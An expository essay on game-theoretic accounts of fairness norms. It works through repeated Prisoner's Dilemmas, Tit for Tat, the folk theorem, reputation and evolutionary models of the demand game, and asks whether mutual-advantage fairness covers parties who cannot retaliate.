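# Game-theoretic accounts of fairness norms, and whether they extend to weaker parties

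## What is a fairness norm, and which ideas from game theory explain it?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used it to explain why people share, take turns and return favours. Their explanations share the idea that fair dealing lasts among parties who keep meeting because those who deal fairly do better than they would by taking the other options open to them.

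Crop-sharing contracts in Illinois are a clear example of a fairness norm. A landowner supplies the land, a tenant supplies the labour and machinery, and the two split the harvest in fixed proportions. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey. The parties could have agreed on any fraction, but in over 90 per cent of cases the tenant took either half or two-thirds, and half was by far the most common share. Soil quality explains part of the pattern, since tenants on the poorer land in the south usually took three-fifths or two-thirds. But within a single county the best farms could yield nearly twice as much per acre as the worst, and in the north most contracts on both kinds of farm still gave the tenant half. Young and Burke conclude that an established share creates expectations about what is fair, and that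 simple fractions help the parties avoid a quarrel that might damage their relationship.

The half-share is a fairness norm. Fairness norms are shared rules for dividing the gains of an interaction, which most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, set a stricter test for social norms in general, under which a person prefers to conform on the condition that she believes enough others will conform and enough others think she ought to. A norm therefore differs from a fixed taste for equality, which would lead a person to share equally whatever others did.

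A landowner and a tenant each contribute to the harvest, and each can deal with someone else instead. They would lose nothing by ignoring a person who has no land to let and no strength to farm. If fairness exists because it benefits the people who practise it, it may not cover that person.

Reciprocity means treating people according to how they have treated you (direct reciprocity) or others (indirect reciprocity). Conditional fairness means treating another party fairly only while that party, or someone acting for it, can reward fair treatment or punish unfair treatment. A landowner who honours the half-share only because the tenant could leave, or could warn the neighbours, is conditionally fair. Impartiality means weighing each party's interests without regard to its power or usefulness, so the tenant's interests would count as much after a crippling injury as before it. Philosophers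 disagree about whether a theory built on mutual advantage can lead to impartiality.

### Five games

Two parties have to produce a good before they can divide it, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms treats these as separate problems in *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007). He illustrates the problem of production with two tired men in a rowboat. If each has his own pair of oars, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both would rather get home than camp on the shore, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they face a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests.

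In Skyrms's numbers the games differ in a single entry. The table gives a player's own payoff, and the partner faces the same table.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| I cooperate, my partner defects | 1 | 1 |
| I defect, my partner cooperates | 4 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |

The remaining games start from a good that already exists.

- In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a cake at the same moment. If the claims fit within the cake, both get what they claimed; if not, both get nothing.
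- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing.
- In the dictator game, one player divides the cake and the other has no move at all.

The ultimatum and dictator games differ only in whether the responder can refuse. An offer in the ultimatum game may come from generosity or from fear of rejection, so experimenters compare it with giving in the dictator game, where fear of rejection can't be a motive.

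### Equilibrium and repetition

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, because defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Both players would do better if both cooperated, since each would earn 3 instead of 2. The Stag Hunt has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both defect.

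The demand game has many equilibria. Two claims of one-half form an equilibrium, since a player who claimed less would get less, and one who claimed more would get nothing. The same reasoning applies to any pair of claims that exactly uses up the cake, such as two-thirds and one-third, or 99 per cent and 1 per cent. Self-interest alone cannot explain the half-share, because it fits the 99–1 split equally well. Working out which equilibrium a group will end up in is what game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection.

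The economist Ken Binmore thinks fairness evolved to solve that problem. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), he compares it to the rule of the road. French drivers keep to the right because traffic needs some common rule, and early humans, in his view, shared fairly because their groups needed one too. The comparison is good in that any common rule is better than none, but it is loose because drivers seldom care which side they use, whereas a person with 1 per cent of the cake cares a good deal about how it is divided.

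The parties also can't always reach the better equilibrium by talking. Binmore uses a Stag Hunt with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Adam now gains from Eve's cooperation whether or not he plans to cooperate himself, so he would promise to cooperate in either case. Eve therefore can't infer his plans from his promise.

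Landowners and tenants deal with each other repeatedly, so game theory can treat their relationship as a repeated game, which the same parties play again and again. The continuation probability is the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Skyrms assumes it is constant because this simplifies the calculation, though he admits the assumption is somewhat far-fetched. With a continuation probability of 0.6, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who always cooperate each get 3 per round, for an expected total of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, while two who always defect each get 2 per round, for an expected total of 2 × 2.5 = 5.

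In a repeated game, players can punish one another for earlier moves. The harshest punishment holds a player to the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 2, because the worst a partner can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well. In the demand game it is zero, because a partner who claims the whole cake leaves nothing. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient and can observe one another, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

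The floor, or minimax payoff, also differs between the ultimatum game and the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the responder can hold the proposer to zero by rejecting every offer. In the dictator game, the recipient can do nothing, so the dictator's minimax payoff is the entire cake. However often the two play, the recipient cannot support a better share by threatening punishment.

### Stability without reasoning

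Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption, used so far, that players look for their best move. Instead, each individual has a strategy, and successful strategies become more common, either because the individuals who use them leave more offspring or because other people imitate them. The same mathematics describes the spread of both genes and customs.

Equilibrium is too weak a notion of stability to explain fairness norms. If everyone in a population demands the whole cake, everyone gets nothing. This is still an equilibrium, because no single player can get any cake by changing their claim. But if a few newcomers demand half, they get nothing against the majority and half each when they meet one another, so their numbers grow.

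The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed a definition that excludes such cases, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). Write π(x, y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A strategy σ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

- π(σ, σ) > π(μ, σ), so that the newcomer does worse against the established strategy; or
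- π(σ, σ) = π(μ, σ) and π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ), so that the newcomer ties against the established strategy but does worse than it when the opponent is another newcomer.

Demanding the whole cake is not evolutionarily stable, because newcomers who demand half can do better. Both strategies earn nothing against someone who demands the whole cake, but against a newcomer, demanding half earns half the cake and demanding the whole earns nothing. Demanding half is evolutionarily stable because, against someone who demands half, a smaller claim earns less and a larger one earns nothing. Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms an equilibrium when everyone plays it, but not every equilibrium strategy is evolutionarily stable, and some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

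The definition does not cover how a population reaches a given state. Theorists also need a rule for how the shares of strategies change over time. They most often use the replicator dynamics, under which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. In the simplest version, a strategy's share of the next generation is its current share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff.

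In Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, half the population initially cooperates and everyone meets partners at random. Cooperators earn 2 on average, defectors earn 3, and the population average is 2.5. The cooperators' share in the next generation is 0.5 × 2/2.5, or 40 per cent. It falls to 30 per cent one generation later, then to about 21, and continues towards zero.

In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, the custom a population ends up with depends on how many of its members cooperate at the start. If a proportion p of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1 + 2p on average and defectors always earn 2, so cooperators earn more only when p is above one-half. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators therefore moves towards universal cooperation, while one with the same payoffs that starts with 40 per cent moves towards universal defection.

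### Payoffs, causes and motives

In Binmore's account, a higher number in these tables means only that the player would choose that outcome over the other, because economists infer payoffs from choices. The numbers are not sums of money, and the players need not be selfish. The theory requires players to pursue their goals consistently, but it does not restrict what those goals are. A player may be pursuing wealth or the relief of famine.

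Suppose the numbers in Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma are sums of money, and each player cares about the partner's money exactly as much as their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each of them, mutual defection 4, and either mixed outcome 1 + 4 = 5. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, so the two are no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the sums of money are the same. An equilibrium analysis therefore cannot by itself show that people are selfish, because it takes their aims as given.

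In evolutionary models, payoffs instead measure how fast a strategy spreads, and a strategy can spread without its holder wanting it to. Binmore gives the example of songbirds, which sing in early spring because singing marks out territory and averts needless fights. The birds don't know or care about this, and sing because of a long chain of chemical events.

The question "why are people fair?" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean why a disposition to deal fairly became common, which concerns causes in a population's history, or why a particular person deals fairly today, which concerns that person's motive. Sometimes the answers coincide. David Hume described a man who reasons that "I learn to do service to another, without bearing him any real kindness", because he foresees that the other will return it. Vampire bats have a similar exchange, sharing blood with unrelated roostmates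 that have fed them before, but presumably without such foresight.

An experiment with young children further separates the cause of sharing from the motive for it. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011), in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*, had pairs of three-year-olds pull a rope together to bring four toys within reach, three for one child and one for the other. In early versions the pairs played several rounds, so the child with three toys might have shared only to keep the partner pulling. The researchers therefore ran a version with a single round and included only those children who understood that it was the last. When the children had pulled together, the lucky child evened out the toys in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent when each had pulled a separate rope.

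Hamann and colleagues suggest that equal sharing spread because, among ancestors who foraged together, anyone who took more than their share would seldom have been chosen as a partner again. Yet the children shared even when the game had no later round in which sharing could benefit them. Only 24 pairs played this single-round version, though, and both children in a pair came from the same kindergarten, so they would almost certainly meet again after the game. The evidence for the evolutionary explanation is weaker still. It comes mainly from the finding that chimpanzees, which depend little on joint foraging, made food available to a partner equally often whether or not the two had worked for it together. The researchers themselves call this evidence indirect.

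According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged, and many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely disliked. A model in which fairness spreads because it benefits those who follow it shows one way the norm could have arisen, but we would need historical evidence to show that it did arise that way.

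Motive matters most when the other party can no longer respond. If a landowner gives his tenant half because he expects the tenant to leave over a smaller share, he loses that reason when the tenant cannot leave. But a landowner who has come to care that the tenant gets half still has a reason to give it, even if such concern became common in the county only because it was profitable.

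## Why does fair dealing pay when the same parties keep meeting?

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume describes two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they worked together on each field in turn, but neither feels any kindness for the other. The man whose corn ripens second would have to help first. He expects no help in return, so he stays at home. His neighbour does the same the next day, and both lose their harvests.

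Hume thinks selfish people can learn that helping a neighbour serves their own interests, because the neighbour will return the help in order to get more of it later. He doesn't think politicians or moralists can cure the selfishness itself. Someone who says "I promise" also has a selfish reason to keep his word, because he accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it. Hume applies this only to what he calls interested dealings, and says that friends still do things for each other without any prospect of advantage.

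The biologist Robert Trivers extended the idea to animals, which make no promises, in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). He used a model to show how natural selection can work against cheats, who accept help and give none back. He applied it to warning cries in birds, cleaning partnerships between species, and human beings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later studied reciprocity through the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which most of the theory has used since.

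### Tit for Tat against Always Defect

Skyrms shows what repetition changes using his Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player gets 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. The probability of another round is again 0.6, and each player keeps the same partner and uses one of two strategies. Tit for Tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Always Defect players defect every time.

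Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout, so each expects the steady cooperator's total of 7.5, and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two strategies meet, they differ only in the first round, which on average 1.5 more rounds follow:

- The Tit for Tat player gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.
- The defector gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7.

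| My strategy | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 5 |

Each round is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the repeated game is a Stag Hunt, because Tit for Tat and Always Defect are each the best reply to themselves. Against Tit for Tat, a player earns 7.5 with Tit for Tat and 7 with Always Defect. Against Always Defect, a player earns 5 with Always Defect and 4 with Tit for Tat.

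The outcome therefore depends on how many people play Tit for Tat at the start. If a proportion p plays Tit for Tat and people meet at random, Tit for Tat players earn 7.5p + 4(1 − p) on average, and defectors earn 7p + 5(1 − p). Tit for Tat players earn more only if 1.5p is greater than 1, so the strategy spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population plays it at the start. In a population split equally, Tit for Tat players earn 5.75 and defectors earn 6, so defection takes over.

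Cooperation also requires a high enough probability, w, of another round. Two Tit for Tat players each expect 3/(1 − w), while a player who always defects against Tit for Tat expects 4 + 2w/(1 − w). The cooperator's total is larger when 3 > 4(1 − w) + 2w, that is, when w is above one-half.

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. With a Tit for Tat partner, a player who cooperates now gives up 1 and gets 2 more in the next round, if there is one. If the probability of a next round is w, cooperating is worthwhile when 2w is greater than 1. The same calculation rules out subtler plans, such as defecting once and then cooperating again.

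A higher continuation probability also lets Tit for Tat spread from a smaller initial share of the population. With these payoffs the share it needs is (1 − w)/w, which is two-thirds when w is 0.6 but only one-ninth when w is 0.9. The share never falls to zero, because a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors gets 4 from each partner, while the defectors get 5 from one another. Skyrms therefore says that the model explains how cooperation can last but not how it began.

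Cooperation may begin through positive correlation, which means that players meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested that cooperation started in families. In Skyrms's example, a few Tit for Tat players among many defectors do better than the defectors if more than two-sevenths of their own partners also play Tit for Tat. At exactly two-sevenths, their average payoff is 7.5 × 2/7 + 4 × 5/7 = 5, which equals the defectors' payoff.

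### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod tested a much wider range of strategies by inviting people to submit computer programs to play the repeated game. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Each player earned 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned 0. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first among 14 entries. It also won a second tournament with 63 entries, in which entrants no longer knew how long a match would last.

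Tit for Tat never outscores its partner in a match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it finishes level or 5 points behind. It won the tournaments on its average score, because many of its partners ended up cooperating with it. Axelrod thought it did well because it was never the first to defect, retaliated promptly, forgave, did not try to beat its partner, and was simple enough for others to understand.

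In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might by chance have announced a different winner. Tit for Tat also had favourable opponents. The programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average, and many of their designers already knew the result of the first tournament and had planned for opponents like Tit for Tat.

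Tit for Tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3, with either Axelrod's payoffs or Skyrms's. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program, which can escape such cycles, finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

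Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 272 strategies. Borufsen's program placed sixteenth, the highest of the original entries, and researchers had trained most of the strategies above it by computer. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but not with lower-ranked opponents, and Knight and colleagues think that exploiting weaker strategies helped them win. "Weaker" here means only that a strategy played less well, since every player had the same moves and payoffs. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from Axelrod's tournaments, which show that reciprocity does well when enough others reciprocate but give no reason to spare an opponent who fails to retaliate.

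### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is much more general than any result about Tit for Tat, since it covers every feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimax payoff. It depends on certain conditions. Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, list three:

- The players care enough about future outcomes.
- They know enough about one another's past actions to hold each other to account.
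- They don't know when their dealings will end.

Binmore explains that the proof relies on punishment. Each player follows a plan that together produces a chosen outcome. If any player departs from the plan, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. Game theorists call this a grim strategy.

Suppose the plan gives a player v in every round, the minimax payoff is m, and the most the player could get in a single round by breaking the plan is b. A player who breaks it gets b once and m in every later round. Keeping to the plan is better if

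v/(1 − w) > b + wm/(1 − w),

which is the same as

w > (b − v)/(b − m).

In Skyrms's game b is 4, v is 3 and m is 2, which again gives one-half. If v is greater than m, the fraction is less than 1, so a high enough continuation probability will sustain the plan. If v is less than m, no continuation probability is high enough, because the player would be better off accepting the punishment. Patience works in the same way as the continuation probability, since a player who cares little about the next round has much the same incentives as one who may never reach it.

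The third condition matters because a known end can destroy cooperation. Suppose both players know that the tenth round is the last. Nobody can reward or punish what they do in it, so both defect. Since they will defect in the tenth round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same argument applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This argument assumes that players reason perfectly. Lehmann and colleagues note that players with limited reasoning or fixed strategies can cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed.

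Versions of the theorem also hold when the players have incomplete information about one another's actions, though theorists have not settled how far it extends when each player has different private information.

Real punishments vary in severity. Binmore's example of a grim strategy is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand one another stones to examine without a written contract and permanently exclude anyone they suspect of misconduct. Among people who live together, punishments are usually much milder, such as a cooler greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away. Binmore thinks people keep them mild because the next offender may be a friend, a relative or oneself. The tournaments with mistakes suggest another reason, since a grim punishment turns one misunderstanding into a permanent loss.

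None of this requires an outside enforcer. Binmore argues that police officers and judges are players too, and that in the long run they will stop doing their jobs properly if their duties conflict with their incentives. He therefore treats laws as carefully written conventions, which last only if the people who enforce them have reason to continue.

### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

A diamond trader may refuse to deal with a cheat who has never cheated him. This is indirect reciprocity, and it can support fair dealing even between people who will never meet again.

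With Skyrms's payoffs, cooperation can be the better choice even for a player who has a new partner in every round. Suppose each new partner treats him as he treated the last one if she has heard about it, and cooperates if she has heard nothing. Let w now be the chance that he deals with anyone again, and q the chance that news of a defection reaches the next partner. Defecting gains him 1 now and loses him 2 in the next round if there is one and the news has arrived. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when 2wq is greater than 1. If w is 0.6, q must be greater than 5/6. If w is 0.9, q need only be greater than 5/9.

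People also need to know why someone defected. A trader who refuses to deal with a cheat has, in one sense, failed to cooperate. If others hear only about the refusal, they may punish him for it, which gives him a reason to let cheats go unpunished. In direct reciprocity both parties already know what happened between them, but indirect reciprocity requires someone to pass on an accurate account, including what the other party had done before.

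Lehmann and colleagues use these requirements to explain how cooperation changed as societies grew. Members of a small foraging band can see nearly everything the others do, but people in larger farming settlements cannot remember every face and favour. Money helps because a seller who is paid at once need not track who owes what. Traders in early states also formed associations in which members' reputations determined how others treated them, and writing made obligations easier to record.

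Other researchers, including Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, have argued that reciprocity works only in pairs and small groups, and that large societies need a further explanation, such as competition between groups with different cultures. Lehmann and colleagues reply that institutions can supply the information and incentives that reciprocity needs at any scale. Their comparison of historical accounts with the theory shows that reciprocity could have held large societies together, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

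Reputation may also protect people who can't retaliate. If a landowner cheats a tenant who is too frail to leave, other tenants may hear of it and refuse to rent from him. The risk of losing them protects the frail tenant more than his own bargaining power would. But if the other tenants expect the landowner to treat healthy tenants well, and don't care what happens to the frail one, the landowner loses no tenants by cheating him.

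### Unequal and wasteful equilibria

In Skyrms's game, mutual cooperation gives both players 3, so they never have to decide how to divide the gains. They do have to decide once they can agree on a pattern of moves. Suppose Adam and Eve both cooperate for three rounds, Adam defects in the fourth while Eve cooperates, and they then repeat the cycle. Adam averages 3.25 a round and Eve 2.5. If either of them departs from the pattern, both will defect for ever and get 2 a round.

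With a continuation probability of 0.8, neither Adam nor Eve can gain by departing from this pattern. Eve does better to accept even the round in which Adam exploits her, because she would lose all the later rounds of cooperation if she refused. The two are equally strong, since they have the same moves, payoffs and minimax payoff. If they had settled on the opposite pattern, Eve would get 3.25 and the pattern would be just as stable. Differences in strength can make the range of stable outcomes even more lopsided.

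Wasteful outcomes can be equally stable. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, however likely they are to meet again. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of strangers who try to build an irrigation system without being able to communicate or coordinate, and who will probably end up close to the worst equilibrium. Reputation can even support spite, which means harming oneself to harm someone else more. Skyrms cites work by Rufus Johnstone and Redouan Bshary on repeated contests, in which an individual that fights harder than is good for it in the short term may gain a reputation that helps it win later.

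Repetition thus turns a conflict of interest into a coordination problem. The parties can sustain cooperation, but they still have to settle on one of many ways to do so, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved to help them choose. In Illinois, repeated dealing can explain why a landowner and a tenant keep to the half-share once both expect it. It can explain equally well why others keep to two-thirds, and it would also support a share only slightly better than the tenant could get elsewhere.

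## Why do populations settle on equal shares, and how often do they fail to?

Repeated dealing lets a group sustain almost any division of the gains, so it can't explain why equal shares are so common. Evolutionary models start with people who make different claims and track which claims spread. In Skyrms's demand game, players can claim only one-third, one-half or two-thirds of a cake. Pairs meet at random in a large population, and neither player is stronger or needier.

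Let x, y and z be the proportions of the population that claim one-third, one-half and two-thirds. Their average payoffs are:

- **Modest players**, who claim one-third, earn 1/3, because their claim fits with any other.
- **Half-claimers** earn (x + y)/2, because they get half the cake from everyone except greedy players.
- **Greedy players**, who claim two-thirds, earn 2x/3, because their claim fits only with a modest one.

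Claiming half is evolutionarily stable whether players can claim any share or only 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In the second case, a population with no half-claimers can also be stable. Suppose half the players are modest and claim 1/3, while the other half are greedy and claim 2/3. Modest players always earn 1/3, and greedy players earn 2/3 only when they meet a modest player, so they average 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. A newcomer who claims half also succeeds only against modest players and averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so claiming half doesn't spread. If greedy players become more common, they meet fewer modest players, earn less than 1/3 and decline again.

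This mixed state wastes a third of the cake on average. A quarter of encounters are between two greedy players, who get nothing, and another quarter are between two modest players, who leave a third of the cake unclaimed. Even the greedy earn less on average than they would if everyone claimed half, but nobody can do better by changing only their own claim.

Which of these states a population reaches depends on its starting mix. Suppose the three claims are equally common. Modest players and half-claimers each earn 1/3 and greedy players only 2/9, so the greedy decline. Half-claimers then earn more than the others, and eventually everyone claims half. Now suppose 60 per cent are modest, 10 per cent claim half and 30 per cent are greedy. Half-claimers earn 0.35, slightly more than the modest, but the greedy earn 0.4. After one generation the greedy make up more than a third of the population.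 Half-claimers then earn less than the modest and die out.

### How often populations miss the equal split

A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) estimated the sizes of these basins for a game in which two players divide ten dimes. They ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 randomly chosen starting mixes.

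| Final state | Runs | Average dimes per player |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| Some claim 4, others 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| Some claim 3, others 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
| Some claim 2, others 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| Some claim 1, others 9 | 38 | 1 |

The reasoning from the cake game also explains the averages. In every mixed state, greedy players earn no more on average than modest players, who always get what they claim. In the mix of 4 and 6, for example, two-thirds of players claim 4, so a player who claims 6 succeeds two-thirds of the time and averages 4.

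When Alexander and Skyrms varied how finely the good could be divided, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to equal shares. The most common mixed state was always the one closest to equality. With a hundred pennies to divide, some members of the population claimed 49 and others 51, which wastes very little. Populations in this model often miss the equal split but seldom end up far from it.

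These percentages depend on treating every starting mix as equally likely, and nobody knows what mix of claims early human groups began with. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced the pattern for three claims in their own simulation. They point out that the explanation so far is at best statistical, because fair division is more likely than not but the mixed state still has a substantial chance. The players in these models are also interchangeable. According to O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, fairness is no longer the expected outcome if a model divides players into visible groups.

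### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms got a much stronger result by dropping the assumption that players meet at random. Half-claimers do well with one another, whereas two greedy players get nothing, so positive correlation favours equal division. He measured correlation with a coefficient e. If a proportion p of the population makes a certain claim, someone who makes that claim meets another who does so with probability

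p + e(1 − p).

When e is 0, meetings are random, and when e is 1, people meet only others who make the same claim. If 10 per cent of the population claim half and e is 0.2, a half-claimer meets another in 28 per cent of encounters. When e is 0.2, the mixed state nearly disappears, and almost every starting mix leads to equal shares.

When e is 0.2, greedy players meet one another more often, so they need more modest players around them to earn 1/3. The mixed state therefore shifts to 62.5 per cent modest and 37.5 per cent greedy. A rare half-claimer meets another half-claimer with probability 0.2 and a modest player with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Its average payoff is (0.2 + 0.5) × 1/2 = 0.35, which is more than 1/3, so claiming half spreads. On this calculation, half-claimers spread whenever e is above one-sixth.

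D'Arms and colleagues doubt that correlation would take this form. Skyrms had suggested that individuals with the same strategy tend to meet because populations don't disperse much. D'Arms and colleagues reply that this makes sense for genes, but that Skyrms gave no reason to think people inherit a tendency to claim a particular share. It also makes some sense where children copy their elders and later deal with others who grew up nearby. But Skyrms meant his explanation to cover people who choose their claims by working out what benefits them, and D'Arms and colleagues argue that such people would choose their partners in the same way.

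Players who claim half would look for one another. Modest players wouldn't care whom they met, since they always get the third they claim. Greedy players would avoid one another.

D'Arms and colleagues simulated these preferences. When only half-claimers sought their own kind, with a coefficient of 0.2, the mixed state regained a basin of attraction. When greedy players also avoided one another to the same degree, that basin grew by about 67 per cent. Adding a penalty for being choosy enlarged it by roughly another 13 per cent, because modest players accept any partner and so avoid the penalty. These are rough estimates, and D'Arms and colleagues set the size of the penalty arbitrarily.

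The earlier calculation shows why it matters who greedy players meet. If only half-claimers seek their own kind, the mixed state stays evenly split between greedy and modest players. A rare half-claimer then meets another half-claimer with probability 0.2 and a modest player with probability 0.4, so it earns 0.3. That is less than 1/3, so claiming half can't spread. If greedy players also avoid one another, they can make up 62.5 per cent of the mixed state, and the half-claimer earns only 0.25. A coefficient of 0.2 was enough in Skyrms's model partly because it made greedy players meet one another more often.

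Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, thinks evolutionary theorists can answer doubts about their models' robustness, but accepts that sophisticated greedy players would avoid one another. In later work, Skyrms replies that greedy players can't keep outgrowing everyone else by avoiding one another, because they run out of modest partners. He also concedes that a mix of greedy and modest players is a real possibility if the pattern of meetings disadvantages half-claimers enough.

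Skyrms has a better reply, based on a model in which players meet at random but can send one another costless signals before making their claims. Cooperative players come to recognise one another and greedy players come to avoid one another, as D'Arms and colleagues expected. Both effects fade with time, but the basin of attraction for equal division is still much larger than it would be without signals.

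### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms did not need to assume any correlation at the start. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid and had each play the ten-dime game with the eight players around them. After each round, every player copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had.

Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When players met at random, a population took about 46 generations to settle. In every run where equal division failed to take over, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players claimed half at the start.

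Equal division spreads from the edges of small clusters. Consider a block of players who claim 5, next to a region where some claim 4 and others 6. A player just inside the block's edge has eight neighbours who all claim 5, and collects 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. A greedy player, who claims 6, at the edge of the region gets nothing from the three neighbours in the block, and collects at most 5 × 6 = 30, when the other five all claim 4. In that case the adjacent player in the block gets 35, so the greedy player switches to claiming 5, and the block grows.

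More extreme greed can succeed briefly. A player at the edge who claims 9 and has five neighbours who claim 1 collects 45 dimes, more than anyone nearby, so all the neighbours copy the claim. But players who claim 9 get nothing from each other, and within a couple of generations equal division has regained the lost ground and spread further.

Players in this model deal with their neighbours and copy the most successful of them. To find out which feature mattered more, Alexander and Skyrms compared fixed neighbours with new random partners each generation, under each of two imitation rules. Equal division won about 9,970 of 10,000 runs with fixed neighbours under either rule, but about 6,800 or 7,000 with random partners, depending on the rule. Fixed neighbours therefore mattered more than the choice of imitation rule.

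This answers well the complaint that Skyrms had simply assumed helpful correlation, because here clusters form as players copy those around them. It doesn't answer the point about choosing partners, because a greedy player on the grid can't move away from other greedy players or look for modest ones. Skyrms later studied social networks that change as people choose their partners. Some of these networks became egalitarian and others developed classes, depending on the details and timing of the process. Rational choice made the classes stable, while imitation tended to break them up.

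Ernst notes that neighbourhoods strongly favour fairness in the demand game but make little difference to cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The effect on fairness is most relevant where people learn mainly from those they deal with and can't easily find others. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that early human groups were closer to this situation than to a large population of strangers, though they call both models artificial.

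### Accidents and the very long run

People sometimes claim an unusual share, by mistake or as an experiment. The economist Peyton Young, who also studied the Illinois crop shares, showed that such rare, random changes favour equal division in the very long run. They eventually push a population out of any stable state, but equal division is harder to leave than the others.

Alexander and Skyrms illustrate this with a population of 10,000, in which about 6,667 people claim 4 dimes and 3,333 claim 6. Everyone averages 4 dimes. Someone who claims 5 will average more than 4 only if more than 80 per cent of the population claim 5 or less, so 1,334 of the people claiming 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same time.

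Equal division is harder to upset than the mixed state. If everyone claims 5, the best alternative is to claim 4, which always earns 4. Claiming 5 remains better until more than a fifth of the population, or over 2,000 people, start claiming more than half at once. If each person experiments independently with a small probability ε, the chance of leaving the mixed state in one jump shrinks roughly as ε^1334, and the chance of leaving equal division shrinks at least as fast as ε^2000. Equal division therefore becomes far more durable than the mixed state as ε gets smaller. In Young's limiting case, the population spends almost all its time dividing equally, a state he calls stochastically stable.

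The waiting time is a serious problem. If one person in a hundred experimented in each generation, only about 33 of the 3,333 greedy players would do so, and not all of them would try claiming 5. Alexander and Skyrms therefore doubt that the result explains much about actual norms. The explanation is more plausible for small groups. By the same arithmetic, in a group of 20 modest and 10 greedy members, it would be enough for five greedy members to switch together.

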